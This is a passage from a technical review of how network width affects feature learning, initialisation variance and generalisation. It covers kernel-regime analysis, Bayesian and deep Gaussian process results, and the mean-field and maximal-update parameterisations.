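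Networks with a large α did worse than the infinite-width kernel, and averaging 20 of them removed most of the difference. Networks with a small α beat the kernel at intermediate dataset sizes. With enough examples they also fell behind, because the kernel's error kept falling while theirs levelled off at a value set by the initialisation variance.

For a network in the kernel regime, Atanasov and colleagues wrote the trained output as f∞ + δ/√n plus smaller terms, where f∞ is the infinite-width predictor and δ is a random fluctuation with mean zero. The average squared error is then

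error(n) = error(∞) + (average of δ²)/n + cross term.

The variance term is positive. The cross term multiplies the errors of the infinite-width predictor by the average shift in the predictions, which is of order 1/n. Atanasov and colleagues concluded that finite width always hurts a sufficiently wide network in this regime. However, their bound makes the cross term negligible only if the infinite-width error is of order 1/n or smaller. If the error is larger, the bound allows both terms to be of the same order, and only the experiments support the conclusion.

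They defined the start of the variance-limited regime as the dataset size N at which initialisation variance makes up half of the error. This size grew roughly as √n, where n is the width. On this task the kernel's error falls as 1/N² and the variance is of order 1/n, so the two are equal when N is about √n. If the kernel's error falls as N^(−β) instead, the regime should begin near n^(1/β) examples. With β at about 0.2, close to what Vyas and colleagues fitted for a kernel on synthetic CIFAR images, doubling the width would multiply that number of examples by about 32. These power laws leave out constants, which can be large. In the FCN of Lee and colleagues, variance already made up a third of the error with 45,000 images.

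Feature learning also reduced the variance. At every dataset size, ensembling removed a smaller share of the error for networks with a small α, and their variance-limited regime began at larger dataset sizes. Widening at fixed α therefore weakens this benefit of feature learning as well as the first. The networks that learned features beat the kernel over a larger range of dataset sizes when they were deeper, and more easily when the inputs had more irrelevant dimensions.

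In another test, wide residual networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles from 512 to about 33,000 training images. Networks with a large α had higher error than those with a small α at every dataset size, and ensembles of small-α networks did best. All the networks had the same width, so the test confirms that feature learning helps but cannot show which width is best.

### A worked error curve

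An invented example shows when the two effects produce a best width. The constants are arbitrary and come from no experiment. Suppose that a network of width n has the test error

error(n) = 0.33 − 0.10/(1 + n/100) + 4/n.

The first term is the error of the kernel predictor. The second is the benefit of feature learning, which is at most 0.10 and has fallen to 0.05 by width 100. The third is the initialisation variance.

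| Width n | Benefit of feature learning | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.410 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.343 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.320 |
| 172 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.3165 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.320 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.325 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.330 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives n/(1 + n/100) = √4000 ≈ 63.2, so the minimum lies near n = 172, where the error is about 0.3165.

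At large widths, the benefit of feature learning is close to 10/n and the variance is 4/n, so the error is about 0.33 − 10/n + 4/n, which rises toward 0.33 as n grows. In narrow networks, the benefit cannot exceed 0.10, while the variance grows without limit as n shrinks. The error is therefore lowest at an intermediate width. If the two coefficients are swapped, so that the benefit is close to 4/n and the variance is 10/n, the error always falls as the network gets wider.

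In this example, averaging an ensemble of four networks reduces the variance term to 1/n, which moves the minimum error to a width of about 46 and lowers it to 0.283. If the trade-off explains a peak in accuracy, ensembles should peak at a smaller width than single networks and beat the kernel by more.

Real networks may also be unable to fit the data when they are narrow. Even when they learn features, ensembling does not remove all of the error due to finite width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* calls the remaining error the bias of narrower width.

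### Why the peak appears in CNN-VEC

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's activations by the same amount, apart from edge effects. This property, called translation equivariance, does not make the class scores insensitive to shifts. The averaging in CNN-GAP makes them insensitive, while CNN-VEC would have to learn this from the data.

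At infinite width in the kernel regime, sharing filters between positions has no effect on CNN-VEC's outputs. A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let xₚ be the patch of the image at position p, out of P positions, and let

f(x) = (1/√(nP)) Σᵢ Σₚ vᵢₚ φ(wᵢ · xₚ).

The filter wᵢ is shared across positions, but each position p has its own output weight vᵢₚ. The NNGP kernel is the average of f(x)f(x′), and the terms of this product contain vᵢₚvᵢ_q for pairs of positions p and q. Because the output weights are independent with mean zero, every term with p ≠ q averages to zero. The kernel therefore compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in the other image, and it would be the same if each position had its own independent filters. The NTK contains the same products, with the same result. In CNN-GAP, all positions share a single output weight vᵢ, so the kernel compares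 every patch in one image with every patch in the other.

In a finite network, the terms with p ≠ q fluctuate around zero. Training can also make a useful filter's output weights similar across positions, so the network responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. This requires the weights to change appreciably, so Lee and colleagues conjectured that a network can exploit equivariance only far from the kernel regime.

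The conjecture was tested by shifting or cropping the test images and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. A CNN-VEC with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as an FCN, which has no equivariance. A CNN-VEC with 128 channels and an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁷ lost accuracy much more slowly, and CNN-GAP was the most robust. Each result was averaged over 20 random seeds, and the networks used the NTK parameterisation and the critical learning rate. The two CNN-VECs differed in both width and penalty, so comparing them does not show how much each contributed.

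For base networks in the NTK parameterisation, training on shifted and mirrored images with early stopping raised accuracy by 3 points for CNN-GAP, 16 for FCN and 23 for CNN-VEC. Lee and colleagues suggest that CNN-VEC can use its equivariance to learn insensitivity to shifts from these images. They did not report how the gain varies with width.

The trade-off may also explain why the CNN-VEC peak depends on L2. Without the L2 penalty, the variance of a single network at the base width hid the benefit of feature learning. L2 removes much of the random initial function and can strengthen feature learning in a finite network, which may be enough to make an intermediate width perform best.

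CNN-GAP fits this explanation less well. It outperforms its kernel even without L2 regularization, yet Lee and colleagues saw no fall in its accuracy as width increased within the range they tested. This may be because pooling slows training, which gives the kernel of a finite network more time to change before the network fits its data. CNN-GAP may therefore need to be much wider before it enters the kernel regime. They did not test this directly by measuring the change in the kernel across widths.

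### Other explanations

#### Stopping time and the search for settings

Andreassen and Dyer compared networks with their linearisations and found that networks of different widths can reach their best accuracy at different points in training. This cannot explain every case, because Atanasov and colleagues trained nearly all their networks until they fit the training data almost exactly, and E and colleagues did the same in the single-neuron task where error rose with width.

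In CNN-VEC, stopping time could affect accuracy through the L2 penalty. An L2 penalty of strength λ takes a time of order 1/λ to act, but Lee and colleagues set the length of training by how long networks took to fit the training images. If wide networks fitted the images sooner, the penalty may have had less time to improve their accuracy. Accuracy would then fall with width even if feature learning did not weaken.

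The coarse grid of penalties could also cause the peak. In the toy network, the penalty that lowers the output by a given amount changes by less than a factor of three between widths of 64 and 512, so a fixed grid could suit one width somewhat better than its neighbours. Without results from a finer grid, it is hard to judge whether this effect is large enough to create a peak.

#### Weak optimisers

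Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes that NTK models perform poorly because they cannot learn features. Common infinite-width models imitate plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas most successful finite networks train with Adam or similar optimisers. Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on web text for 40,000 steps, replacing its fully connected blocks with one of several alternatives. Kernel blocks with the standard update did worse than ordinary blocks with a frozen first layer. Neither could learn features, so something else must have caused the difference. Kernel blocks with an update modelled on Adam performed about as well as the partly frozen blocks across a range of widths.

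Sernau's "NTK" contains only the gradients of the last layer, so it corresponds to what this report calls the NNGP kernel. The experiment shows that the optimiser can matter greatly, but it does not establish how much worse frozen features are than learned ones. Sernau expects the frozen and unfrozen versions to converge at infinite width, but left testing this to future work.

This expectation rests on a theorem. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every possible feature, so training can give the useful ones larger output weights instead of changing the features. The theorem shows that suitable output weights exist, but training on a finite dataset may not find them. When the output weights start at zero, training them with gradient descent or Sernau's modified Adam always produces a predictor of the form Σₐ cₐ k(x, xₐ). Wei and colleagues proved that, for the NTK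 of their two-layer network, every predictor of this form needs far more examples on their task than a regularised network does.

Weak optimisers also cannot explain the main comparisons between networks and kernels. Lee and colleagues solved the kernel regression exactly and trained their finite networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* used Adam to train convolutional networks in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes, and Atanasov and colleagues did the same with residual networks. Feature learning still performed better on CIFAR-10.

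#### A random kernel that does not change

An intermediate width can be best even without feature learning. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) derives the exact test error of regression with the NTK of a finite random network, when width, number of examples and input dimension are all large. This kernel depends on the random weights but does not adapt to the data. For some settings of the noise, the ridge penalty and the initial weights, the error in the limit of very small width is lower than at infinite width. In those settings, the error is lowest at an intermediate width.

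The random initial kernel is harder to rule out as an explanation than the optimiser, because every finite network starts with one. L2 regularisation and early stopping helped a linearised CNN-VEC with 512 channels far less than they helped the ordinary network, which is evidence against this explanation. If the random kernel alone caused the peak at intermediate width, the peak should also appear when linearised networks of several widths are compared.

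### An experiment to separate them

A sweep over the width of CNN-VEC could test all of these explanations, with one set of networks at α = 1 and another with α proportional to 1/√n. Every network would need a penalty from a fine grid, tuned separately for each width and output scale, and a training time of several multiples of 1/λ. The explanations lead to different outcomes:

| Cause of the peak | Expected outcome |
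|---|---|
| Variance against feature learning | Peak at α = 1 but not with α proportional to 1/√n; ensembles peak at a smaller width |
| Training too short for the penalty | Peak disappears at α = 1 with longer training |
| Coarse search | Peak disappears at α = 1 with a finer grid |
| Random kernel that does not change | Linearised networks show the peak too |
| Weak optimiser | Peak disappears at α = 1 when Adam replaces plain gradient descent |

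Another control would test the role of equivariance by comparing CNN-VEC with a locally connected network, which has the same layout and infinite-width kernel but separate filters at each position. If CNN-VEC peaks because finite networks can benefit from shared filters, the locally connected network should show a much weaker peak or none. CNN-VEC's robustness to shifts should also decline with width at α = 1 but persist when α√n stays constant.

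## Do Bayesian networks also have a best finite width?

Some Bayesian networks predict best at a finite width and get worse beyond it. This happens on small datasets and in some convolutional networks. For large fully connected networks with a single output, current theory predicts that finite width only rescales the kernel, which a different prior at infinite width could also do.

### Width without a training procedure

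A Bayesian network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over its weights θ, usually made of independent Gaussians with variance σ². The training data turn the prior into a posterior,

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T − |θ|²/(2σ²)),

where L is the squared loss and T, called the temperature, is the assumed variance of the label noise. As T goes to zero, only weights that fit the training data exactly keep any probability.

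Helias and colleagues point out that this setting does not depend on the learning rule. There is no learning rate or stopping time to complicate a comparison of widths. The posterior is also the distribution that gradient descent with an L2 penalty eventually reaches if each small step includes the right amount of random noise, a procedure called Langevin training. At infinite width, Bayesian predictions come from the NNGP kernel rather than the NTK, so results on Bayesian networks are only indirect evidence about the kernel predictor.

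Although the prior looks like an L2 penalty, averaging over the posterior can give a very different answer from minimising the penalised loss. In the toy network at width 10,000, minimising the loss with λ = 0.01 gives an output of 0 for a target of 1, as calculated earlier. With σ² = 1 and T = 0.01, the weights at this minimum have the highest posterior density, but the average output over the posterior is close to 1/(1 + T) = 0.99. This is because weights near zero occupy so little volume that nearly all the probability lies where the weight vectors u and v have length about √n.

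Much of the theory below concerns single networks drawn from the posterior. Their average squared error includes the variance among their predictions, which is absent from the squared error of their average prediction.

### How a hidden layer adapts the kernel

Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argued that infinite Bayesian networks perform worse because data cannot change their kernel. The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer, Y = XWV + noise, where W holds the weights into the n hidden units and V the weights out of them. For a fixed W, each column of outputs is Gaussian with covariance

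(1/n) X W Wᵀ Xᵀ + T I.

This is regression with a kernel that depends on W. The posterior gives more weight to values of W whose kernels make the observed outputs likely, so the kernel adapts to the data.

Under the prior, the kernel of a wide network varies little. With four inputs and prior variance 1/4 for the hidden weights, the matrix WWᵀ/n averages over the n independent columns of W and approaches I/4 as the width n grows. The relative spread of its diagonal entries is √(2/n), which is 141% at width 1 and 14% at width 100. At infinite width, the kernel is the same as in linear regression without a hidden layer.

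Aitchison tested this with 20 inputs and 10 outputs, estimating the probability of the data from 64,000 random draws of W. When the targets came from a network with 1, 2 or 4 hidden units, the matching width gave the best predictions on new data. This is expected because exact Bayesian inference is optimal when the prior describes how the data arose.

Real data do not come from the prior, so Aitchison also tested two kinds of mismatch, both with a generating network of width 4. In one, the generating network received inputs 100 times larger than those the fitted networks saw. In the other, it received only the first of the four inputs. Performance peaked at a finite width in both cases. A larger prior variance would have removed the first mismatch but not the second, where the kernel has to favour one input over the others.

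#### Depth, convolution and the most probable weights

In deep linear networks, the variance of the kernel under the prior grows in proportion to depth and falls in proportion to width, so the data can change the kernel most in narrow, deep networks. When the inputs had spatial structure, the kernel variance also grew with depth in convolutional networks, which share filters across locations. In locally connected networks, which use separate filters at each location, the variance hardly grew with depth and fell as the image became larger. Separate filters average over more independent weights, which Aitchison suggests may be why locally connected networks perform much like infinitely wide ones.

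The argument does not carry over directly to networks trained with L2 regularization. In a deep linear network, each hidden layer's kernel lies between the input kernel and an output kernel computed from the labels. If the weights are drawn from the posterior, these kernels stay close to the input kernel when the width is much larger than the number of outputs. The aim of L2 training is to find the most probable weights, and for these, width changes the overall size of the kernels but not their shape. The shape can therefore still depend on the labels in a wide network, and Aitchison noted that this extra flexibility might lead to overfitting.

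A gradient-trained network also moved far from its infinite-width kernel. In a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation with that kernel was about 0.5 at the first layer and almost zero at later layers, while the correlation with the output kernel rose. This shows that the network adapts its representation, but the experiment did not compare accuracy across widths.

### Deep Gaussian processes

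Narrow networks can represent fewer functions than wide ones, and this disadvantage can hide any harm from large width. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, separated the two effects with deep Gaussian processes. In these models, each hidden unit is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, and the units' values are the inputs to the next layer. With a suitable kernel, one unit per layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, so extra width adds no capacity.

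Pleiss and Cunningham proved that a deep Gaussian process nevertheless becomes an ordinary, single-layer one as its width grows. Given the values of the first layer, the output is Gaussian with a covariance that depends on those values. The whole model is a Gaussian process only if this covariance is the same for every draw of the first layer. In a wide model, the covariance barely varies between draws because it depends on an average over many independent units.

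For example, suppose that the first layer has the kernel k₁(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2d)) for inputs of dimension d, and the second has exp(−|h − h′|²/(2n)), where h and h′ are the vectors of n hidden values. As n grows, |h − h′|²/n approaches its mean, 2(1 − k₁), and the second kernel becomes

exp(k₁(x, x′) − 1).

This kernel depends only on the distance between x and x′, so the model applies the same smoothness everywhere and fits a step function poorly. A model of width 1 fits the step well because its hidden function can move inputs on opposite sides of the jump farther apart.

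The same reasoning applies to Bayesian neural networks. Their average prediction is a mixture of kernel predictors, each with its own kernel, and the labels determine how much weight each kernel receives. At infinite width the mixture contains only one kernel. Increasing depth makes the prior less Gaussian, which is the opposite of the effect of increasing width.

#### Measured best widths

Pleiss and Cunningham compared widths on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training examples and 4 to 26 inputs. They drew samples from the full posterior and gave models of different widths the same prior mean and covariance. They tuned the prior to suit the infinitely wide model, so the comparison did not favour narrow models.

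| Model | Data | Best width |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process, 2 layers | six small regression datasets | often 1 or 2 |
| Bayesian neural network, 2 layers | the same datasets | usually 8 to 16 |
| Fully connected network trained with stronger L2 | MNIST | about 1,000 |
| Residual networks with 8 and 14 layers, trained with L2 | CIFAR-10 | about 500, at most 1,000 |

For deep Gaussian processes, performance fell almost steadily as width increased. Width 2 performed best, but perhaps only because the model of width 1 was difficult to sample. The neural networks needed more units because each unit contributes only one basis function. With the prior covariance held fixed, three-layer deep Gaussian processes predicted better than single-layer ones on five of the six datasets.

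The last two rows of the table come from networks trained with an L2 penalty, not from Bayesian inference. Pleiss and Cunningham included them because L2 training is a search for the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. They warn that the trend may not hold when the penalty is weak or absent. On MNIST, weakening the penalty removed most or all of the loss of accuracy at large width and tended to improve accuracy overall.

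These rows are weaker evidence for the Bayesian argument than the first two. The penalty stayed fixed as the networks grew, and the MNIST networks divided each layer's output by the square root of its width, as the toy network does. Some of the decline on MNIST may therefore come from a penalty that is too strong for wide networks. Pleiss and Cunningham acknowledge that other settings might change the result for residual networks.

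### Fully connected networks with as many units as examples

The NNGP limit keeps the number of training examples N fixed while the width n goes to infinity. Physicists often let both grow at a fixed ratio N/n, because in practice n is not much larger than N. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2020) solved this case for networks without nonlinearities by integrating over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each integration leaves the same problem with one fewer layer and the kernel multiplied by a number.

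At zero temperature this number cancels in the average prediction, as in the nonlinear case mentioned earlier, so width and depth affect only the variance of single draws. For one hidden layer and a prior variance of 1, the finite network multiplies the infinite-width variance by a factor Q that satisfies

1 − Q = (N/n)(1 − r/Q), where r = yᵀK⁻¹y/N.

The quantity r compares the training targets with what the prior expects. It is about 1 if the targets look like a typical draw from the infinitely wide network, smaller if they are weaker or simpler, and larger if they are stronger or more complicated. Solving the equation for two values of r gives:

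| Width n | Q for r = 0.25 | Q for r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 10N | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| N | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| N/10 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

As the network narrows, Q moves from the prior's value of 1 towards r. Narrowing the network therefore reduces the error when r is below 1 and increases it when r is above 1. Li and Sompolinsky found that, at any depth, the error either only rises or only falls as width increases, so these networks have no best intermediate width. The theory requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, because otherwise a linear network cannot generally fit arbitrary targets.

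*Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) compares trained hidden layers with random ones, which shows how much learned features contribute. Helias and colleagues cite a result that, in deep linear networks learning from a teacher network, feature learning affects the test error only at second order and above in the perturbation expansion. The first correction to the infinite-width error is therefore not evidence of useful features. Whether learned features help also depends on the data. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies features after a single gradient step on inputs with one dominant direction, and finds that the outcome depends on how strong that direction is and how well it aligns with the target.

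#### Nonlinear networks and the choice of prior

*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) extended the one-number result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. In *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023), Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues concluded that a finite network of this kind can never beat an infinite one with the best prior variance for the output weights. The number Q always appears multiplied by that variance, so an infinitely wide network with a different prior variance has exactly the same kernel. This offers an explanation for the 2020 finding that fully connected networks gained nothing over their kernels.

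The result seems to contradict the best widths of 8 to 16 that Pleiss and Cunningham measured, and they had already tuned their prior for the infinite network. The most likely explanation is that their networks lie outside the theory's range. The theory assumes that the width, the number of examples and the input dimension are all large, whereas they used as few as 4 inputs and far fewer hidden units than examples. Li and Sompolinsky showed that when a network has several outputs, like the ten in Aitchison's example, the single number becomes a matrix with one row and one column per output. A finite network can then adapt to relations between the outputs.

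### Why convolutional networks can gain more

Aiudi and colleagues then replaced the fully connected hidden layer with a convolutional one whose feature map is flattened, as in CNN-VEC. Let Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) compare patch i of one image with patch j of the other. Up to constant factors, the kernels of the three architectures are:

| Architecture | Infinite width | Finite width |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | K | Q K |
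| Locally connected | Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ | Σᵢ Qᵢ Kᵢᵢ |
| Convolutional | Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ | Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ |

A finite convolutional network can give some patches more weight than others. It can also compare patches at different positions, which its infinite-width kernel does not do. Aiudi and colleagues call this local kernel renormalisation. Changing the prior variance cannot reproduce this effect, because it multiplies the whole kernel by one number.

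The labels determine the weights Qᵢⱼ. For a network with many more channels than training examples,

Qᵢⱼ ≈ δᵢⱼ + (1/n) [ỹᵀKᵢⱼỹ − Tr(KᵢⱼK̄⁻¹)],

where n is the number of channels, K̄ is the infinite-width kernel matrix, ỹ = K̄⁻¹y, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term in the brackets is large when the similarities between patches i and j match the similarities between labels.

Two images with two patches each show the effect, although the formula is meant for large training sets. One image has a pattern only in its first patch, and the other has the same pattern only in its second. With a linear hidden layer, the infinite-width kernel between them is zero, so the label of one image doesn't affect the prediction for the other. If both labels are 1, the formula's first term is positive for the patch pair (1, 2) and its second term is zero. The weight Q₁₂, which a locally connected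 network doesn't have, then becomes positive, and the finite network treats the images as similar. If the labels are 1 and −1, Q₁₂ becomes negative.

#### A best number of filters

To test the theory, Aiudi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. They chose a very small prior variance for the output weights, which makes the variance of single draws negligible, so any effect of width on the theoretical error comes from the average prediction. They varied the filter size from small patches up to the full 28 × 28 image, which makes the network fully connected.

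The fully connected network's test loss fell steadily with width towards its infinite-width value. Networks with filters of size 14 and 7 did better than their infinite-width limits. Their loss was lowest at about 50 filters, then rose towards those limits as width increased. These networks, whose architecture is close to CNN-VEC, therefore have a best finite width in a setting where the variance has almost no effect.

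The hidden representations also matched the theory's prediction. Aiudi and colleagues measured how training changed the similarity between hidden activations, using random inputs with labels from a linear rule. With N/n fixed at 1, the change vanished as fully connected networks and datasets grew, but persisted in convolutional networks. They trained these networks with Adam, so the prediction held outside the Bayesian setting.

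Aiudi and colleagues list three cases where the theory does not rule out useful feature learning in fully connected networks: when the dataset is about as large as the number of parameters, when the optimiser does not sample from the posterior, and when the outputs are divided by n instead of √n. Their convolutional theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### The theory in 2026

An exact solution already existed for deep linear networks, including those covered by *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024). Baglioni and colleagues extended both kinds of kernel renormalisation to deep nonlinear networks by assuming that each layer's random kernel fluctuates as it would in a linear network. In a fully connected network with one output, the factors from all the layers then multiply into a single number, so the 2023 argument about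 the prior also applies to deep networks, as far as the approximation holds.

They checked the predictions by sampling from the posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and random data. The theory accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference in both training and test loss between finite and infinite width. For ReLU networks on random data, the predicted finite-width and infinite-width losses crossed at about three layers. Whether finite width helps can therefore depend on depth, even when the kernel changes only in scale.

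The approximation fails when a network is deep and has many more examples than units per layer. With 2.5 examples per unit in each layer and at least six hidden layers, the training and test losses on a CIFAR-10 task suddenly dropped well below the approximation's predictions. The drop appeared with all four sampling methods and was more pronounced in larger networks at the same ratio. Before it, the samplers stayed on a plateau that looked like the final distribution, sometimes for millions of steps, so a comparison of deep Bayesian networks can depend on when the sampling stops.

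A different line of theory asks how many features a dataset can reveal. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied data from a teacher network with one hidden layer, whose width is proportional to the input dimension d. The i-th hidden unit contributes with a strength that falls as i^(−β), with β > ½. As the number of examples N grows, the units become learnable one after another, each at a sharp threshold. The number of learnable units, which they call the effective width, grows as

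(N/d)^(1/(2β))

until it reaches the teacher's full width. With β = 1, four times as much data doubles it. Girardin and colleagues found the same form of law for the best width of quadratic networks with a weak penalty. Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic, but simulations matched it.

Networks trained with Adam did best near the effective width, and wider ones overfitted directions that could not be learned from the data. The ideal Bayesian learner, however, reached the lowest possible error at the teacher's full width, because averaging over the posterior prevents the unlearnable units from fitting noise. This agrees with Aitchison's first experiment, in which the best width was that of the network that generated the data.

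## Is wider always better under a different scaling?

Width alone does not stop a network from learning features. In the experiments on the output scale α, feature learning did not depend on the width n when α was proportional to 1/√n. Some scaling conventions are designed to keep feature learning independent of width, and in most experiments that use them, performance improves with width.

### Mean-field scaling

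For a network with one hidden layer, mean-field scaling divides the output by n instead of √n,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x),

and multiplies the learning rate by n. Each unit's gradient is of order 1/n, so the larger learning rate lets the unit change by an amount of order one. The name comes from physics. In the limit, it is enough to follow how the whole population of units is distributed, without tracking any single unit.

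The toy network becomes f = (u · v)/n. If the kernel includes the extra factor of n in the learning rate, it is again Θ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, with mean 2. Write e = f − y for the training error. A step with learning rate ηn replaces u by u − ηev and v by v − ηeu, so that

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − ηeₜΘₜ + η²eₜ²fₜ

Θₜ₊₁ = Θₜ − 4ηeₜfₜ + η²eₜ²Θₜ.

In the NTK parameterisation, the last term of the first equation and the last two terms of the second have a factor of 1/n, so the kernel changes less during training as the width grows. Mean-field scaling has no such factor, so width affects only the starting values. The initial output varies by about 1/√n between random starts, and the initial kernel by about 2/√n.

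In a very wide network, training therefore starts from an output of 0 and a kernel of 2. With a target of 1 and η = 0.25, it proceeds as follows:

| Step | Output, mean-field | Kernel, mean-field | Output, NTK | Kernel, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 2.41 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2.67 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
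| end | 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 2.00 |

With very small steps, the mean-field kernel would grow by 41% to 2.83, the same percentage increase that α = 1/√n produced. With a single input, the kernel can change only in size, but with many inputs its eigenvectors can change too.

### The maximal-update parameterisation

In deeper networks, different layers need different corrections. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked these out and called the result the maximal-update parameterisation. The conventions are easiest to compare if every factor of n in the network's formula is moved into the weights and learning rates. Each entry below gives the typical size of an initial weight, followed by the learning rate for plain stochastic gradient descent, both up to constants:

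| Layer | Standard, with a stable learning rate | NTK | Maximal-update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1; 1/n | 1; 1 | 1; n |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√n; 1/n | 1/√n; 1/n | 1/√n; 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√n; 1/n | 1/√n; 1/n | 1/n; 1/n |
| Change in the last hidden layer's units | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |

Without the second row, the last column is mean-field scaling, so the two conventions agree for networks with one hidden layer.

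The maximal-update parameterisation makes the initial output weights smaller by a factor of √n, so the gradient passed back to each hidden unit has size 1/n instead of 1/√n. To compensate, the learning rates of all earlier layers are n times larger than in the NTK parameterisation. Between hidden layers, a step changes each weight by about 1/n, and these changes add up to order one over the n incoming units. The input layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its changes don't add up in this way and it needs a learning rate proportional to n.

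Dividing the output of a standard network by √n and using a constant learning rate is enough to make the later hidden layers learn features. The first hidden layer would still hardly change, so Yang and Hu's parameterisation gives it a larger learning rate. They proved that this is the only stable parameterisation of its kind in which both the effect of every layer's update and the initial output weights are as large as stability permits.

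#### Kernel or features, but not both

Yang and Hu considered every convention that scales the initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width. They kept those in which activations and outputs stay bounded at infinite width and training changes the network's function. Each of these either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with width. It therefore does not rule out the catapult mechanism, which takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width.

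The same analysis shows that the initial function must be zero in any infinitely wide network that learns features. The trained function then has no randomness from the initial weights. Under the maximal-update parameterisation, widening a network therefore removes initialisation variance without removing feature learning. If performance peaks at intermediate width because widening trades feature learning for lower variance, the peak should disappear under this scaling.

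The single-neuron task of E and colleagues fits this prediction, since the rise in test error with width nearly disappeared under mean-field scaling.

### Does performance then improve with width?

Yang and Hu tested their infinite-width limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. Word2Vec learns a vector for each word so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Few-shot learning on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, requires a network to adapt to new characters from a handful of labelled examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network beat the NTK baselines and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. In the NTK limit, the word vectors were essentially random because training never changes the hidden layer.

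The infinite-width calculation was possible because an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer, d inputs and k outputs behaves like a network with only d + k hidden units and a particular, non-random start. The infinitely wide toy network is therefore equivalent to f = u · v with two hidden units, starting from u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). These experiments are good evidence that feature learning can persist at infinite width, but we can conclude less from them about deep nonlinear networks.

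*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* compares the two parameterisations more directly, using four-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and set up to behave identically at width 128. In the NTK parameterisation, wider networks learned more slowly and had higher test error, and their kernels aligned less with the target. In the maximal-update parameterisation, wider networks learned slightly faster. The comparison covers only early training, so slower learning may account for some of the difference in error. Even so, changing only the scaling reversed the effect of width on learning speed.

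#### Agreement between widths

The main experiments in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* tested how wide a network must be before further widening makes no difference. All used the maximal-update parameterisation. The image models were versions of ResNet-18, a residual network, trained on CIFAR-5m and on about a million ImageNet photographs. The language models were transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on web text. In most runs the networks trained on each example only once, or on heavily altered copies of it, so they had little opportunity to memorise the training set.

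The width at which the loss curves came together depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | one pass through 5 million images | about 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes with heavy augmentation | close to 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that practitioners use. As the networks widened, the agreement extended beyond average loss to their outputs on individual test examples, their hidden representations and, in transformers, the patterns of attention between words. On CIFAR-5m, even the fluctuations from large learning rates and small batches matched across widths early in training. In the standard parameterisation, the fluctuations differed, and training did not converge at some widths with a learning rate that worked at others.

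On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. The wider the network, the later this happened. A width that behaves like infinite width in a short run may therefore be too small for a long one.

#### An exception with noisy labels

Networks of different widths behaved less alike when trained repeatedly on the same data. On 200,000 CIFAR-5m images, their training losses still differed at the largest widths, although their test performance converged. The loss curves of a small ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained on ImageNet at different widths separated sharply after about five passes through the data.

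In one experiment, some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. The researchers had trained the networks repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. Averaging an ensemble's predictions removes most of the variance from initialisation, so the wide networks' extra error must come from their average prediction. The researchers suspect that greater width makes results worse only when networks see the same data many times.

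Regularisation may remove some of these exceptions. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, label noise made the error rise with width when the ridge penalty was fixed, but not when the penalty grew in proportion to the width. *More Is Better* (2023), by Simon and others, shows that more features help in random-feature regression when the ridge penalty is tuned. Neither result covers learned features, but both are reasons to test whether a tuned penalty would restore the advantage of the wide networks.

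### Transferring the learning rate

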